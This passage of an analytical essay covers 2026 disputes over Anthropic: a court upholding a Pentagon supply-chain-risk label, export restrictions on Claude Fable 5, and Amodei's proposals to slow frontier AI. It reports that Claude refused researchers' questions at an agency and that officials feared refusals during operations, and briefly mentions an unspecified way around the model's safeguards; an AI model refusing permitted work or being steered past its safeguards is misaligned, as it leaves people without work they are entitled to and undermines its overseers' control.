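The majority relied partly on evidence of Claude's behaviour. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people would die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

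This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make the geniuses safe by training them to refuse terrible orders from everybody, including their owner. Such training would offer some protection against a dictator, but a general can't easily tell in advance whether the AI will refuse only terrible orders. The majority accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain the military even if the company did nothing further to the model. Officials could therefore disagree about whether the same training is a safeguard or a supply chain risk.

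Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, sides with the Pentagon, arguing that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. There is also a democratic argument for this position, since voters can remove a president who misuses a lawful power but can't remove Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei himself counts AI companies among the possible owners to worry about.

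However, the government didn't need to blacklist Anthropic to avoid depending on it. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer said at the hearing that the Pentagon could choose not to buy the model. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version after delivery. These facts weaken the case for an emergency, although nobody is obliged to sign a contract with limits they dislike.

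Anthropic had challenged the September ruling by mid-November, but until it wins, contractors who use Claude for Pentagon work are at risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now be able to use the 2018 law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with military needs. If so, the next AI company that wants to limit what its models do will risk losing far more than one contract.

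The government has also shown that it can cut customers off from a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday in June 2026, and it was offline by Friday. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* describes a private letter from the Commerce Department that restricted access for people abroad and for foreign nationals inside the United States. The reason was apparently a way around the model's safeguards that Amazon's chief executive had raised with the administration. Officials used export law to impose the restriction, so a measure that Amodei recommends against China became a way to control Anthropic. Later versions of Fable were back on sale by the autumn.

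None of this amounts to nationalisation, and neither case involved anything like a country of geniuses. The main objection to going further is one of Amodei's own worries. A government that took sole control of the geniuses would remove the danger of a rogue company but would also create the conditions for a dictator. Leicht therefore wants security measures that spread some of the power, so that an elected government has a say without being the only owner.

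### Making it arrive later

In a January essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In another essay eight months later, he wrote that companies must slow down. His views changed less than these statements suggest, but he did change his mind on an important point.

Amodei argued in January that if one company stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, because the recipe is so simple. If every company in the democracies stopped, he argued, authoritarian states would continue, and he couldn't see how anyone would persuade them not to. But he allowed for what he called a slight moderation, in which democracies could deny autocracies chips for a few years and use some of the resulting lead to build more carefully.

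| | January 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | Untenable, apart from a slight moderation | Necessary |
| Companies in democracies | Common standards and limited rules | Limits on the rate of progress, preferably by law |
| China | No way to persuade it to stop | Attempts at agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause |
| Chips | Deny them to gain time | Deny them to keep the lead while slowing |
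| A halt by democracies alone | Rejected | Rejected |
| Main evidence | The trend in AI's abilities, and laboratory tests | AI speeding up AI research, and the attack on Hugging Face |

The September plan can be read as a decision to start using the lead over China to slow down. Chip controls create the lead, embedded evaluators check that companies use it for safety, and China remains the reason not to stop altogether. But Amodei now wants a longer delay than before. In September he thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. In January, as Fortune (2026) reported, he thought powerful AI might arrive within one to two years. The delay is hard to call slight when it is as long as the entire wait he expected in January.

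He also answered the January argument about competitors. A company that slows down alone loses its place, but a law could bind every frontier lab in the country, including those that would never volunteer. He could have made this point in January, when he already favoured a common legal framework for American companies, but he had since changed his estimates of the danger and of what researchers could learn in the extra time. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists the work he had in mind, from fixing leaky test environments to finding out what happens inside the models.

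China is harder to bind to a slowdown. The New Indian Express complains that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It adds that in the KU Leuven model a trailing country stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and taking away its chips doesn't make it more afraid. Beijing may well see the plan as a trick. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state-run Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

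ChinaTalk's article on slowing down is more hopeful, because if American labs held back new models for six months, Chinese labs would have nothing newer to learn from during that time. Limiting American computing power would shrink the lead more than holding back models would, though less than one might expect. Suppose each step of progress requires multiplying computing power, and a lab's supply quadruples every year. Giving up half its chips would set the lab back six months, and the setback wouldn't grow as long as its remaining supply kept quadrupling every year.

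The article estimates that China would trail by 13 to 14 months if it had no one to follow. In that case, the United States might just keep its lead through a one-year delay, but probably not through a two-year one. The estimate depends on how much Chinese labs' progress really relies on American labs, which nobody outside those labs can measure well. The estimate is a decent argument for a modest slowdown without a treaty, but a poor one for a long pause.

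Slowing AI development also requires a way to measure its pace. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability is developed, so somebody has to specify that level. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause". The New Indian Express objects to Amodei's comparison with the SALT arms talks for a similar reason. Satellites could count missiles, but AI's rate of self-improvement is closer to underground nuclear tests, which the 1963 test ban treaty left out because other countries couldn't reliably detect them.

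Amodei's November proposal partly avoids the problem by regulating time. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, and he wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares this to a control rod in a reactor. The comparison is a good one because the wait has the most effect when development is fastest. If training a new model takes six months, a 90-day wait lengthens each round by only half. If AI learns to build its successor in a day, the same wait limits a lab to about four rounds a year, while Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow about 25.

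But the rule doesn't limit how much each new model improves, and it exempts safety research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic decides where safety work ends and capability work begins. Outsiders would need good access to the company's records to check the waiting period, so the evaluators matter more than the number of days.

Many critics think the company proposing these rules would gain the most from them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that costly rules will stifle new companies. It also questions the evaluators' independence, since Anthropic has hired Accenture to do the job for $1 billion over five years. Banks also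 pay their own auditors, and those auditors have not always been strict. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects instead that government officials would escape scrutiny. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off.

Amodei's positions on state law and liability are some evidence against the charge of self-interest. As TheZvi notes, he wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A large company seeking rules that benefit it would normally ask for the opposite of both. Such a company could still benefit from rules that smaller companies can't afford to follow, so it matters a great deal whether the law applies only to the largest labs.

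By December most of the slowing was still voluntary. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the September essay within two days, according to The New Indian Express. Within three days of the essay, Trump dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax". The White House accord and the talks with China followed, but neither limited the pace of AI development. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

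Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and held back the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches is unimpressed by the move. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and nobody outside the company can confirm when the next training run was due to start. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October investor filing. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, though its exact length is uncertain.

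Outside scrutiny has also fallen somewhat short of what was promised. TheZvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but says they haven't given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property. That reason is understandable, but any company or government could use it to refuse an inspection.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". TheZvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant countries joined it. If he would, his objection is that China might not stop, and better ways of checking an agreement could change his mind. If he wouldn't, the disagreement is about whether the benefits of AI are worth the remaining risk, and better verification would not settle it.
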